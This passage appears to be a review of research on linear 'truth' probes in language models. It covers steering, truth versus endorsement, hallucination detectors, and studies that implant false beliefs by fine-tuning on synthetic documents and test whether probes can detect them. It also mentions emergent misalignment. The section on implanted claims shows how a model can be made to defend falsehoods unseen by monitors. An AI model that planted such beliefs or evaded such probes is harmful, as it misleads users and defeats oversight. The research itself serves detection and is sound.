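Probes trained only on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes their result as a two-dimensional subspace in which one direction carries a truth signal common to both kinds of statement and the other depends on polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated.

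In an invented example of how this could work, one coordinate records truth and the other records whether the two names in the sentence belong together, a feature that Marks and Tegmark call "close association".

| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Peru | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Peru | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |

Training a difference-of-means probe on the two affirmative statements gives the direction (2, 2), which mixes truth with association. This probe gives both negated statements the same score, 0, so it cannot separate the true one from the false one. Training on all four statements gives (2, 0), which classifies every statement correctly. The general truth direction exists in the representations either way, but the probe cannot isolate it from the affirmative statements alone.

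How well a single direction captures truth may also depend on how much the model knows. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* found that, in small language models, a single direction underperformed a full linear probe by a wider margin when the model could produce fewer of the facts.

### Which models have a consistent truth direction?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked whether probes create the truth direction themselves. They replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers and trained four types of probe on statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes on the real model, so the direction comes from the model's training.

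Bao and colleagues then trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations, for six topics and eight Llama models. The probes failed on every topic for Llama 2 7B, generalised on four for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, and on five for Llama 3.1 70B. Only for the 70B model fine-tuned to follow instructions did they generalise on all six. Bao and colleagues conclude that consistent truth directions appear in more capable models. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, a lenient threshold, since 0.5 is chance level. Generalisation also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple facts transferred well to negated facts in a model's middle layers, but not in its early ones.

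For Llama 3.1 8B, Bao and colleagues also trained probes on simple affirmative and negated statements and applied them to other kinds of text. The probes worked on statements joined by "and", but for several topics they worked somewhat less well on statements joined by "or". They also transferred to MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and TriviaQA (trivia questions). On MMLU, they generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU. Putting three wrong answers among the five examples in the prompt made almost no difference.

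In a practical test, a probe filtered the model's answers to trivia questions. Without the filter, 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. The filter is useful because, for every 100 answers, it discarded about 16 wrong ones and only 4 right ones, but the probe still classified about 29 wrong answers as true.

### Why would predicting text produce a truth direction?

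The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who are otherwise sceptical of truth probes, argue that a language model might predict text better by distinguishing true statements from false ones, even though much of its training text is false. Some critics argue that a system built only to predict the next token has no reason to keep track of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, for example, but still needs accurate beliefs about companies to make a profit. They add that accurate beliefs do not help with every task, so whether a given model has them is a question for experiments.

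Azaria and Mitchell give an example of how representing truth could help a language model predict text. A text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is more likely to go on to describe a historical misconception, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, turned this idea into a model small enough to analyse mathematically. They assume that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They support this with a collection of news articles in which two events from the same article are both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is indirect because the label marks events reported as not having happened, rather than false claims.

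Each training sequence in the experiment has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that doesn't use the first pair does best by giving the correct second attribute a probability of about $\rho$. A model that detects whether the first pair is correct can give the correct second attribute a probability near 1 after a correct pair, and spread the probability across the possible attributes after a wrong one. With many possible attributes, this lowers the loss by the entropy of $\rho$, which is 0.72 bits per sequence if 80% of sequences are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

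Even this small incentive was enough to produce a linear truth encoding in a one-layer transformer trained on 99% true sequences. The model memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 training steps. The truth encoding appeared suddenly after about 7,500 steps, around the time the model became less confident after false pairs.

The mechanism compares what the model has memorised with the text it is given. An attention head adds contributions from the subject and the attribute, and training makes these nearly opposite for a correct pair. Suppose that "France" contributes (3, 1), "Paris" (−3, −1) and "Rome" (1, −3). France and Paris cancel to (0, 0), while France and Rome add to (4, −2). The model then rescales the whole vector to a fixed length, so when the pair cancels, everything else in the vector gets larger. This makes the next prediction more confident and puts true and false pairs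 on opposite sides of a flat boundary. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no such boundary exists in their simplified model without the rescaling.

They saw the same two phases when they trained small transformers on English sentences. They also found a sign of the same behaviour in Llama 3 8B, which gave the correct answer 4.55 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. They present their mechanism as one possible route to a truth direction, since large models have many more parts and learn from much messier text.

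### What steering adds

The probe evidence so far shows only what researchers can read from a model's activations. Harding's criteria for representation also require that the model use this information, which it might never do. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations, a method called steering, and checking whether the model's answers change.

To find where to intervene, Marks and Tegmark first took a prompt claiming that Chicago is in Canada and replaced its activations, one layer and token at a time, with those from a prompt about Toronto. Some of the activations that most affected the model's answer were over the statement's last word and full stop. They then gave Llama 2 statements about Spanish words, each followed by "This statement is:", and measured the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". To make a false statement look true, they added $\theta$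 to the activations at the end of the statement, scaled so that the probe would score the average false statement like an average true one.

Let $D^-$ and $D^+$ be the average probability differences for false and true statements without steering, and $D^-_*$ the average for false statements with it. The effect is

$$\frac{D^-_* - D^-}{D^+ - D^-}.$$

The score is 0 if steering changes nothing, and 1 if the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. The reverse test subtracts $\theta$ from the model's activations on true statements. These results are from Llama 2 13B.

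| Probe's training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |

A direction learned from statements about cities can almost reverse the model's true/false labels for statements about Spanish vocabulary. The two probes trained on cities classify the Spanish statements about equally well, but the difference-of-means direction has a much larger effect on the model's labels. A probe's accuracy therefore does not show how much the model relies on the direction the probe finds.

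The third row shows that a direction can affect a model's judgements of truth without being a good measure of truth. The probe trained on likely text classifies truth poorly, but its direction still changes many verdicts. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because likely and true statements coincide in the Spanish dataset, but they leave the question open.

Steering also changes the answers a model writes freely. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each attention head of Llama 7B, and the best one classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly. They then shifted the outputs of the most accurate heads in the truthful direction as the model wrote each token. On Alpaca, a version of Llama fine-tuned to follow instructions, this raised the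 share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. Part of such a gain can come from the model declining to answer, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and stronger steering made answers less helpful. The gains were smaller on three other benchmarks.

Strong steering might disrupt a model in ways unrelated to truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* controls for this by comparing the effect of steering on the probability of correct tokens with its effect on random ones. Steering along one direction also doesn't show how many dimensions the model uses to represent truth. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) swapped parts of the activations between correct and incorrect examples from TruthfulQA. The effect on the models' predictions was greatest when the swapped part had between one and five dimensions.

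Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models encode a general truth direction but may not use it to produce truthful answers. They studied Llama 3.3 70B with statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Steering along directions specific to one of these domains made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along a direction that classified statements in every domain made the model perform slightly worse. The transfer that Marks and Tegmark found from cities to Spanish words is evidence of some shared mechanism, but both datasets consist of simple facts.

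Adding $\theta$ changes whether the model labels a statement as true, but it doesn't change what a Spanish word means. These experiments are therefore evidence that the model represents its own endorsement of a statement.

### Truth or accepted belief?

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements are too uncontroversial to distinguish truth from being "commonly believed" or "verifiable". TruthfulQA helps with part of this problem because its questions target popular misconceptions. But its reference answers come from trusted sources, so a direction that represents what well-informed people believe would fit them too. In Ravfogel and colleagues' small model, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject in the training data. Bao and colleagues similarly write that, because language models learn largely by imitating human text, truth probes, including their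 own, probably capture the overlap between widely accepted human beliefs and objective facts.

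## When a model is confidently wrong, what does a truth probe report?

A truth probe might track either what is true or what the model accepts as true. Most of the tests described so far cannot distinguish the two, because they use statements about cities, chemical elements and Spanish words that a capable model mostly judges correctly.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, half of them correct. It endorses 90% of the correct answers and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. Now take a probe that measures endorsement perfectly and nothing else, giving every endorsed answer a score of 1 and every rejected answer a score of 0. For a random correct answer and a random wrong one, the probe has the right order with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a tie with probability 0.18. Its AUROC for correctness is therefore

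$$0.81 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.18 = 0.90.$$

Although the probe's overall AUROC of 0.90 looks good, its AUROC for correctness is 0 on the 100 conflict cases, where the model rejects 50 correct answers and endorses 50 wrong ones. A larger test set with the same mix of cases would not reveal the problem, because the overall AUROC would stay at 0.90. The researcher has to find enough conflict cases and score them separately.

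### Collecting answers that a model misjudges

Lu collected conflict cases from four open models fine-tuned to follow instructions: Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. The questions were 5,549 mathematics problems with numerical answers and 17,856 questions about which actor played a given character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times, with random sampling so that its answers varied. Lu kept the questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer, and randomly picked one of each for each question.

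In a separate turn, Lu then asked the model "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" about each answer, and the model replied "Yes" or "No". Lu kept the pair only if, for each answer, the model's probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. The activations come from the last token of the answer, before the yes-or-no question, so a probe cannot simply pick up the model's reply to it.

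Combining the two labels gives four types of answer. These are the counts for two of the eight combinations of model and subject.

| Type | Correct? | Endorsed? | Qwen2.5 7B, maths | Llama 3.1 8B, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 2,139 | 927 |
| B | yes | no | 168 | 1,853 |
| C | no | yes | 1,719 | 293 |
| D | no | no | 588 | 2,487 |

Types B and C are the conflict cases, in which the model misjudges its own answer. In this sample, Qwen2.5 7B endorsed about three-quarters of its wrong answers in mathematics, while Llama 3.1 8B rejected two-thirds of its correct answers about films.

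### Separating correctness from endorsement

If a model endorses correct answers more often than wrong ones, a difference-of-means probe trained on correctness mixes the two properties. Lu's design separates them by comparing answers that differ in one label while the other stays the same. With $\mu_A$ to $\mu_D$ as the average activations of the four types, the endorsement direction is

$$W_{\text{meta}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\big],$$

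and the correctness direction is

$$W_{\text{truth}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\big].$$

The two add up to $\mu_A - \mu_D$, the contrast between correct, endorsed answers and wrong, rejected ones. If the labels always agreed, a researcher could measure only this contrast.

Averaging in this way does not guarantee that the correctness direction ranks conflict cases correctly. In an invented example, a correct answer moves an activation by (1, 1), a wrong answer moves it by (−1, −1), and endorsement moves it by (0, 3) or (0, −3). The formulas then give an endorsement direction of (0, 6) and a correctness direction of (2, 2).

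| Type | Activation | Score on (0, 6) | Score on (2, 2) | Score on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, endorsed | (1, 4) | 24 | 10 | 1 |
| B: correct, rejected | (1, −2) | −12 | −2 | 1 |
| C: wrong, endorsed | (−1, 2) | 12 | 2 | −1 |
| D: wrong, rejected | (−1, −4) | −24 | −10 | −1 |

The correctness direction scores C above B even though it is exactly the direction in which correctness moves the activations. This happens because correctness and endorsement both affect the second number, and endorsement has the larger effect. The direction (1, 0), which ignores that number, classifies every answer correctly. So if $W_{\text{truth}}$ fails on conflict cases, the activations may still contain information about correctness that a differently fitted probe could use. The same thing happened with the unrelated feature $f$ in the earlier covariance-correction example.

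### Which label do the probes follow?

Lu first trained an ordinary difference-of-means probe using only correctness labels from one subject, then tested it on the other. In all eight tests, the probe tended to rank wrong but endorsed answers above correct but rejected ones, with an AUROC for endorsement between 0.567 and 0.874. Because the two labels are opposites in these conflict cases, its AUROC for correctness was between 0.126 and 0.433.

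The two separated directions gave the following results on conflict cases from the subject they were not trained on. Each figure is an average over the layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth.

| Model | Trained on → tested on | Endorsement direction, AUROC for endorsement | Correctness direction, AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | maths → films | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | films → maths | 0.670 | 0.368 |
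| Llama 3.1 8B | maths → films | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | films → maths | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | maths → films | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | films → maths | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo 3 7B | maths → films | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo 3 7B | films → maths | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The correctness direction did worse than chance in every row, although the 95% confidence interval for OLMo 3 7B in mathematics includes 0.5. The test did not force this result, since both figures in a row could have been high. Directions trained on either subject showed the same pattern on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and a two-option version of TruthfulQA, where the endorsement direction had an AUROC between 0.544 and 0.823 and the correctness direction between 0.206 and 0.487.

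The correctness direction usually failed even on new questions from its own subject, so changing the subject does not fully explain its failures. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B in mathematics, where the correctness direction reached an AUROC of 0.693 for correctness, slightly above the endorsement direction's 0.652 for endorsement. When Lu applied this mathematical correctness direction to films, the AUROC fell to 0.222.

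A regression on all four types of answer shows that the correctness direction still contains information about correctness. The regression compares answers to the same question and estimates how much endorsement and correctness each add to the score. When the direction was trained on mathematics and tested on films in Qwen2.5 7B, endorsed answers scored 0.85 standardised units higher than rejected ones, and correct answers scored 0.35 higher than wrong ones. In all eight tests, the effect of correctness was positive but smaller than the effect of endorsement.

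To catch confident errors, the direction has to separate correct from wrong answers among those the model endorses. In the same example, the regression's interaction term between the two labels reduces the difference between correct and wrong answers to about 0.15 among endorsed answers and raises it to about 0.54 among rejected ones. The direction therefore helps least with the errors the model is confident about, at least in this example.

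Lu also tested simpler explanations. The endorsement direction might have been tracking an answer's length or its likelihood as text, but correcting for both left the results in the main tests much the same. It might also have reflected a general tendency to say "Yes", so for the exam questions and TruthfulQA, Lu had the models judge answers with the letters X and Y, and swapped the letters' meanings between two prompts. The endorsement direction still did better than the correctness direction in all 16 tests, though four of these results were uncertain because the models rejected very few correct answers in those tests.

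The study does not estimate how often a model is confidently wrong in ordinary use, because it included only questions that produced both a correct and a wrong answer, with the model confident about both. For OLMo 3 7B in mathematics, 1,584 questions produced both kinds of answer, and the model was confident about both in only 362 of them. Lu also notes that self-judgement may reflect familiarity, fluency or a habit of agreeing, as well as any real assessment of correctness. The directions are differences between averages, so the study does not test nonlinear probes or probes designed to predict correctness in one task. Such probes might succeed where these fail, as the invented example shows.

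### Errors that come from real associations

If familiarity contributes to endorsement, some errors should be much harder to detect than others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* gives the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, which often appear together in training text. A model can use this association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which the paper counts as correct. (Obama in fact taught law in Chicago and studied elsewhere, so "taught" would be a better verb.) The model can use the same association to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", when the answer is Honolulu. By contrast, a model with no information about someone called Brenda Johnston may give "Portland" as her birthplace simply because it is a plausible city.

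The researchers sorted errors into these two kinds by blocking attention from the name to the rest of the prompt and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. A large change means the answer depended on what the model had stored about that person. They called an error associated if the change was greater than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Out of 12,293 questions, Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

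The researchers then trained detectors to distinguish correct answers from one kind of error at a time, using 1,000 examples of each. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token of the prompt to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the last token of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
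| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person or thing named | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last two rows use the model's confidence in its answer and the fame of the subject instead of activations, and neither helps detect associated errors. Probes on activations detect these errors better than chance but far less well than unassociated errors, even though the researchers trained them on labelled examples of associated errors. Results were similar for Mistral 7B, where the best probe scored 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones.

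The model's processing explains part of the difference. For correct answers and associated errors, much of the stored information about the name reaches the end of the prompt and makes the activations there differ from one question to the next. For unassociated errors, less of it arrives and the activations stay closer together, so a probe can learn to recognise them as a group. The researchers saw the same contrast when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on questions that led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, compared with only 33% when it was trained and tested on associated errors.

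Associated errors are also more common for subjects people are likely to ask about. The study grouped the questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. In the least-viewed group, 1% of Llama 3 8B's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most-viewed group, the figures were 14% and 34%. So a probe that catches most errors about obscure people may miss a larger share of the errors about famous ones.

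Part of the difficulty comes from how the study defines an associated error. An error counts as associated if it depends on the name at least as much as a typical correct answer does, so these errors resemble correct answers in one way by definition. For the same reason, attention-based detectors were partly bound to do well on unassociated errors. The activations at the name and at the end of the prompt are better evidence because they were not used directly in the labelling. The study also did not prompt the models to judge whether their answers were correct. It shows that the probes respond to the recall of stored information, which probably contributes to endorsement but is not the same thing.

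### Changing the model and leaving the world alone

In the British prime minister example, the fact changed while the model stayed the same. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead made models treat false claims as true and checked whether the truth probe's readings changed. Because the facts stayed the same, a probe that tracked truth would give the same readings as before.

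The researchers implanted 24 false claims into Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. They chose claims that conflict to varying degrees with what the model had already learned.

| Kind of claim | Example of an implanted falsehood |
|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Event before the training cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
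| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The researchers compared three ways of implanting a claim in a model. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the most effective of 20. The second, which worked poorly, was editing the weights that link a subject to a fact. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, was training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

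The fine-tuned models used the claims well beyond the topics they were trained on. One model, trained on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, used the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven. The models also kept asserting many of the claims when directly challenged. One was trained on the claim that Kansas voters had approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections, which they had actually rejected. It still gave the implanted result after being told "You were just finetuned on something false". A model given the same claim through a system prompt reverted to the real result when challenged.

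Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe by fitting logistic regression to the changed model's activations on 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions. They then applied it to questions with two possible answers, one true and one matching the implanted claim. They counted a claim as implanted on a question only if the probe labelled the false answer true and the true answer false. Although the probe's training labels were accurate, this happened on most questions for both the fine-tuned and the prompted models, except with the most egregious claims.

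We would expect this from the fine-tuned models if the probe tracks endorsement, since they also defended the claims and reasoned from them. The prompted models are harder to explain because they used the claims in related tasks but often gave them up when challenged, and the probe's readings did not reflect that difference. If these readings measure endorsement, they measure what the model accepts in its current context, which may be less stable than what it learned in training.

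### What can a probe trained to find implanted claims detect?

A standard truth probe's training data contains no implanted falsehoods, so adding some might help. To test this, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false answers on 59 of these 60 topics, with the implanted falsehoods labelled false, and tested it on the remaining topic. They included the implanted true claims so that the probe could not succeed just by recognising which claims came from synthetic documents.

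This adversarial probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the events after the training cutoff and three of the five events before it. Slocum and colleagues conclude that a linear probe cannot distinguish these claims from genuine knowledge. The test shows only that directions learned from the other 59 topics failed on these claims. In a space with thousands of dimensions, some direction would almost certainly separate the true statements about any one topic from the false ones, but a researcher would already need to know which were false to find it.

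If the cutoff date is right, the model was trained only on false documents about events after it, so a probe could at best detect traces of the fine-tuning or how plausible the claim is. For events before the cutoff, the training text contained the truth, but fine-tuning overrode it well enough that the probe missed most of the false claims.

The model may have accepted even the implanted claims that the probe caught, because a claim's activations can be distinctive for other reasons. Slocum and colleagues broke down an adversarial probe's direction using a sparse autoencoder, which decomposes activations into features that are easier to interpret. Some of the features responded to false statements, such as conspiracy theories, while others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something is normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used to implant the claims contain more words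 expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, so the probe may partly have detected the documents' style.

Another test supports this interpretation. When the researchers left the implanted true claims out of the probe's training data, the probe detected more of the false events from before the cutoff. Without those examples, the probe could treat signs of synthetic data as signs of falsehood. A model may register that a claim came from synthetic data without disbelieving it, just as a person can remember that a fact came from an unusual source without doubting it. To show that the model disbelieves a claim, a researcher would need evidence that the model uses the difference the probe detects, for example by rejecting the claim in situations where it matters.

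Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every synthetic training document saying that it was false and was meant to change the model's beliefs. This weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little effect on its belief in the others. Implanting failed completely only when they trained the model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend that the claims were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model answered normally, so a model can evidently learn to assert something without coming to believe it.

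### Speaking in character

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* studies that difference directly. Its main experiments use Llama 3.3 70B and 15 historical characters, ten of them real people such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. The researchers wrote false statements that each character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

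A system prompt made the model identify itself as the character every time, but it barely changed which statements the truth probe classified as true. Falsehoods the character would believe scored higher than those the character would reject, but they stayed in the range typical of false statements. Adding biographical facts to the prompt or fine-tuning the model on 300 in-character answers gave similar results.

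More intensive training had more effect. One method, Open Character Training, gives the model a written description of a character's outlook and trains it to prefer answers that fit. The researchers also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers, in this case bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. They scaled the probe scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. To test the models' behaviour, they asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" and posed questions whose answers depended on the false claim. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

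| Training | Shift in probe score | Defends false claims when challenged | Reasons from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not fully comparable. The first two use the characters' false beliefs. In the last row, the shift is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the percentages cover 13 kinds of statement. Even so, the probe does not simply measure how firmly a model defends a claim. Open Character Training produced about as much defence as the bad medical advice, but less than half the shift. Across individual statements, the model was more likely to defend claims with higher probe scores, but the correlation was only 0.21.

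The researchers also trained a probe to distinguish falsehoods a character would have believed from those the character would have rejected. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. So the model does represent what a character such as Darwin would have believed, but the truth probe does not detect it.

The claim that the aether exists is false, and the model also judges it false when it is not playing a role. Unlike Lu's conflict cases, these statements therefore cannot show whether a probe follows truth or the model's endorsement. They do distinguish truth and endorsement from what the model is currently saying. If a truth probe measured only assertion, its readings should have changed as soon as the model started talking as Darwin.

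This seems to conflict with the finding that persuasive prompts reversed the probe's verdicts on the same model. The content of the prompts is a more likely explanation than how the two studies present statements to the model, because the role-play results hardly changed when the researchers rescored them using Slocum and colleagues' method. Slocum and colleagues' prompts argued for a particular claim and gave supporting detail, whereas a role-play prompt describes who is speaking. A model could treat the first as evidence and the second as an instruction about style, though neither study tests this.

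### How well does endorsement explain the readings?

The direct evidence that truth probes track what a model endorses comes from Lu's four models, which have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and from difference-of-means probes. For Llama 3.3 70B, the evidence is indirect. Probe readings change when researchers change what the model accepts, and mostly stay the same when they change only the role it plays, but none of these studies tested a probe on that model's own confident errors. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, and none of these experiments includes a more capable model. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on such questions, so cases where the model's answer conflicts with the truth are harder to find, but that gives no reason to expect a probe to match the facts when the model is wrong.

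Recall of stored information could explain many of the same results. A model that strongly associates Obama with Chicago may well endorse Chicago as his birthplace, and fine-tuning on 40,000 documents creates strong associations as well as acceptance. Recall is a less natural explanation of Lu's mathematics results, because those answers require several steps of calculation and the endorsement direction still transferred between mathematics and films. A more decisive experiment would ask models to judge the errors that their own associations produce. If a probe gave lower scores to the errors a model rejected than to those it endorsed, even though recall was equally strong for both, that would favour endorsement as the explanation.

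Neither explanation is complete, because some information about correctness remains. When endorsement was held fixed, Lu's correctness directions still scored correct answers somewhat higher. Llama 3.1 8B had a usable correctness direction within mathematics, and the best probe for associated errors reached 0.69. Training on conflict cases might produce a better probe in mathematics, where no outside fact is missing.

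## Can a probe predict errors that the model itself does not notice?

A probe can detect an error even when the model endorses its answer. If researchers check a model's answers against outside sources and train a probe on the results, the probe can learn which internal conditions tend to accompany errors, such as weak recall of a name. It can use those conditions to predict errors even if they do not make the model less confident. This ability is the best reply to the view that truth probes detect only what the model endorses.

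Suppose a model endorses all 1,000 of its answers. For 600 of them the activations show strong recall of the subject, and 60 of these answers are wrong. For the other 400 recall is weak, and 160 are wrong. Endorsement is the same for every answer, so its AUROC for detecting errors is exactly 0.5. Now take a probe that gives every weak-recall answer a higher error score. There are 220 × 780 = 171,600 pairs of a wrong and a correct answer. The probe puts 160 × 540 = 86,400 of them in the right order and ties on 70,800, so

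$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{86{,}400 + 35{,}400}{171{,}600} \approx 0.71.$$

As in the example of the office-holders, the probe relies on a correlation and has no access to the facts themselves.

### When a probe and the model's answer disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared linear probes with direct questions on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The model's answer to a direct question was the one it gave the higher probability. The probes were trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect. For GPT-J, the probe was more accurate than direct questions by 0.7 percentage points on general yes-or-no questions, 4.5 on science exam questions and 20.6 on CREAK, a set of true and false claims.

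Liu and colleagues rarely found the probe confident in the right answer while the model was confident in the wrong one. In most disagreements between the two, which some researchers had described as models "lying", either the probe or the model was unsure. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often it was right. Only CREAK had many cases of confident disagreement, and there GPT-J's own answers were right 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the pattern.

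The probe had also learned from labelled examples, which the model had not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, the model's direct answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, although the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on the yes-or-no questions. So a probe can outperform a model partly because it was trained on labelled examples, and its success does not prove that the model had hidden knowledge of the answer.

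Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found a stronger signal of errors by reading the activation at the answer itself instead of at the end of the reply. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the answer is "Hartford". For Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia questions, reading there raised the probe's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. The best method based on the model's output reached 0.75.

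Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. This improved accuracy in trivia, mathematics and common-sense reasoning, with gains of 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions that the model usually got wrong. Part of the gain in those groups is expected because the model's usual answer is rarely right, so the overall gains are better evidence that the probe can identify correct answers. The probe was comparing answers to the same question, so it cannot have succeeded just by recognising hard questions. They conclude that a model can encode the correct answer and still repeatedly give a wrong one.

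Orgad and colleagues trained probes to identify patterns of error on trivia questions, and found repeated errors harder to recognise. The probes identified questions to which a model gave more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model. For questions to which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. This fits the finding in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that errors based on a strong association look much like correct recall.

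### Training on labels from web searches

Trivia answers are easy to label because they can be compared with short reference answers. A typical chatbot reply is harder to label because it contains many claims, and each one needs checking. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to check names, dates, citations and similar details in models' replies. A detail counted as invented if the search contradicted it or could not confirm it.

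The labels contain errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a separate test, the labelling system found 81% of 904 planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of correct details.

Obeso and colleagues trained two kinds of detector on these labels. One was a linear probe. The other added LoRA adapters, which are small trainable changes to the model's weights, and so altered the model being probed. They compared both with semantic entropy, which samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings vary. These results are for Llama 3.3 70B. The medical questions were not in the training data.

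| Method | AUROC, general replies | AUROC, medical replies | Invented details caught at a 10% false-alarm rate, general replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 72% |

Han, Band and colleagues also found that activations predict factuality well in long replies (*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*). Their comparison of detection methods included open models with up to 405 billion parameters.

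Obeso and colleagues also asked the models whether particular sentences in their own replies contained a hallucination. The models' answers had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on short trivia replies, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long ones. Fine-tuning the models on labels for this question helped only slightly and, unlike in Liu and colleagues' experiment, did not make their answers highly accurate.

On long replies, the probes scored much higher than the models' own judgements, which suggests that activations contain signs of error that self-judgement misses. The comparison is imperfect because the models judged whole sentences, while the scores in the table are for single details. Obeso and colleagues also did not report separate results for invented details that the model defended.

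The signal is useful for preventing wrong answers, but acting on it also loses many correct ones. In one test on short factual questions, researchers stopped Llama 3.3 70B whenever the probe's score passed a threshold. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. For every 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95 and correct ones from about 212 to 96.

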